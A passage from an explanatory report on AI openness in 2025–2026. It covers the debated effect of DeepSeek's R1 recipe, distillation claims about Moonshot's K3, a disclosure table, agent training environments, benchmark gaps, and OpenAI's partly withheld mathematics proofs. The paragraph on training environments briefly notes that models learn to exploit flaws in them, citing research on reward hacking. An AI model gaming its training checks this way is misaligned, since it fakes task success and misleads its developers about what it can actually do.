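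A steady gap could even mean that the release kept open models from falling further behind. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how fast closed and open models would have improved without R1, which nobody can observe.

The timing in AISI's figures gives little support to a large, immediate effect. Open models were still six to ten months behind for most of 2025, when the recipe was new and dozens of teams were using it. The gap narrowed in 2026, but by then there were other possible causes, including distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, though Semafor notes that some experts doubted this. thezvi thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation for K3 but far from all of it. If distillation can narrow the gap, the narrowing in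 2026 is poor evidence that the published recipe caused it.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

By late 2026, anyone could find a working algorithm for training a reasoning model, but the data was much harder to find. The table shows what outsiders could get from four kinds of developer.

| Model | Weights | Training method | Training data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute | Published | Published | Published | Published |
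| R1, from DeepSeek | Published | Published, without code | Amounts and samples | Published |
| GPT-OSS, from OpenAI | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Total chip-hours |
| Leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI acted on Altman's remark about the wrong side of history by releasing GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that outsiders could run and modify. It did not give them the means to train one.

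DeepSeek explained much more, but Stanford CRFM found that the company didn't make clear how much of V3's training text, including the e-books, it had collected from the web itself and how much came from existing public datasets.

Companies now also compete over training environments for agents. R1's training needed only problems with known answers. To train an agent to fix software, a developer needs a runnable copy of the program with a bug in it, tools for reading and changing the code, and tests that pass only if the fix is correct. The algorithm can stay nearly the same, but building thousands of these environments takes a lot of work, and each may contain flaws that the model learns to exploit.

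Chinese companies have published some of their methods for doing this. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek described how it had generated more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 tasks for them, which gives other developers a method to try. The closed companies have said much less, so the AI Security Institute's researchers had to build substitutes when they tried to repeat Anthropic's work on reward hacking.

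V4 Pro's results fit the idea that environments are now an important secret. The model scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's tests in mathematics, where R1's kind of training works well.

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of three tests | 96% | 98% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
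| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |

Better environments at American companies could explain the large gaps in software and hacking. But V4 Pro was just as far behind on abstract puzzles, which don't require an agent. The software and puzzle tests were also private or nearly so, and V4 Pro may do worse on questions it hasn't been prepared for. More computing power could explain much of the difference too.

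Chinese companies generally still publish their weights. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are both open, and Moonshot planned to release K3's weights too. Alibaba has been more selective. It published a modified version of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, but withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. This selectivity matters to universities because so many of their experiments in 2025 depended on Qwen.

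Commercial pressure could lead others the same way. Moonshot told investors in July 2026 that it planned to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited by thezvi. Shareholders may be less willing to give away a model that was expensive to train. But many Western customers came to use Chinese models only because the weights were open.

### OpenAI's unexplained mathematics

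On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In early October, it released 722 manuscripts written by a model that the public could not use. Like the researchers who had tried to copy o1, mathematicians outside OpenAI could see what one of its models had achieved but not how it had done so.

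Mathematics should suffer less than most fields when a company hides its methods, because readers can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. By contrast, they could not use o1's answers to check a claim about how the model was trained.

The results have been difficult to check. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that OpenAI had translated only about 300 of them into a form that a computer can verify. Researchers found explanations and formulas that made no sense, and results that other people had already proved. OpenAI published a log of its changes, which soon included corrections and retractions.

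Even computer verification can leave doubts. OpenAI supplied its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. In October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the paper's proof, which is easier for people to read, still needs checking.

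OpenAI withheld another proof altogether. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be sure it is correct before releasing it. This is a reasonable way to avoid publishing a mistake, and OpenAI had just been criticized for publishing too much too quickly. But it prevents anyone outside OpenAI and the committee from checking the proof in the meantime.

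Mathematicians also want to know how often the model failed. Guillen (2026), in *It Is Time for a New Deal for Mathematics*, asks what anyone learns from ten solved problems if the company doesn't mention failing at another 10,000. OpenAI did give a total for the October release. It had set the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%, not counting any retractions. The total doesn't show which problems the model failed to solve or what it tried, information that could save other people from repeating its failures.

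OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which recommended that companies disclose the model and the prompts behind such results. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI disclosed neither. The group had also advised companies not to try advanced problems on internal models. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* explains that the group feared a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. Guillen says that scientists have had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see the models' findings.

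Some of the complaints are not about secrecy. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected that mathematicians had never asked for the work and called the size of the release a demonstration of power. It would presumably have objected just as strongly if OpenAI had published every prompt. Many mathematicians would also have struggled to read 722 manuscripts from a fully open model.

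OpenAI also has a safety reason for keeping some models private. A model that can solve unsolved problems may also be good at finding flaws in software, and K3's tests show how little a company can do about misuse once the weights are public. This is a stronger argument against releasing the weights than against naming the model, listing the failed problems or printing the prompts, because none of those would let anyone run the model.

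The secrecy has already affected mathematicians' work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said the October release had apparently wiped out the entire research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. They had spent months or years on problems without knowing that OpenAI's model was working on the same ones. Some also feared that they had helped the model by discussing unpublished ideas with AI tools. Outsiders can't check whether this happened without OpenAI's training data, and Buckmaster suggested that some researchers might respond by talking less openly about their work.
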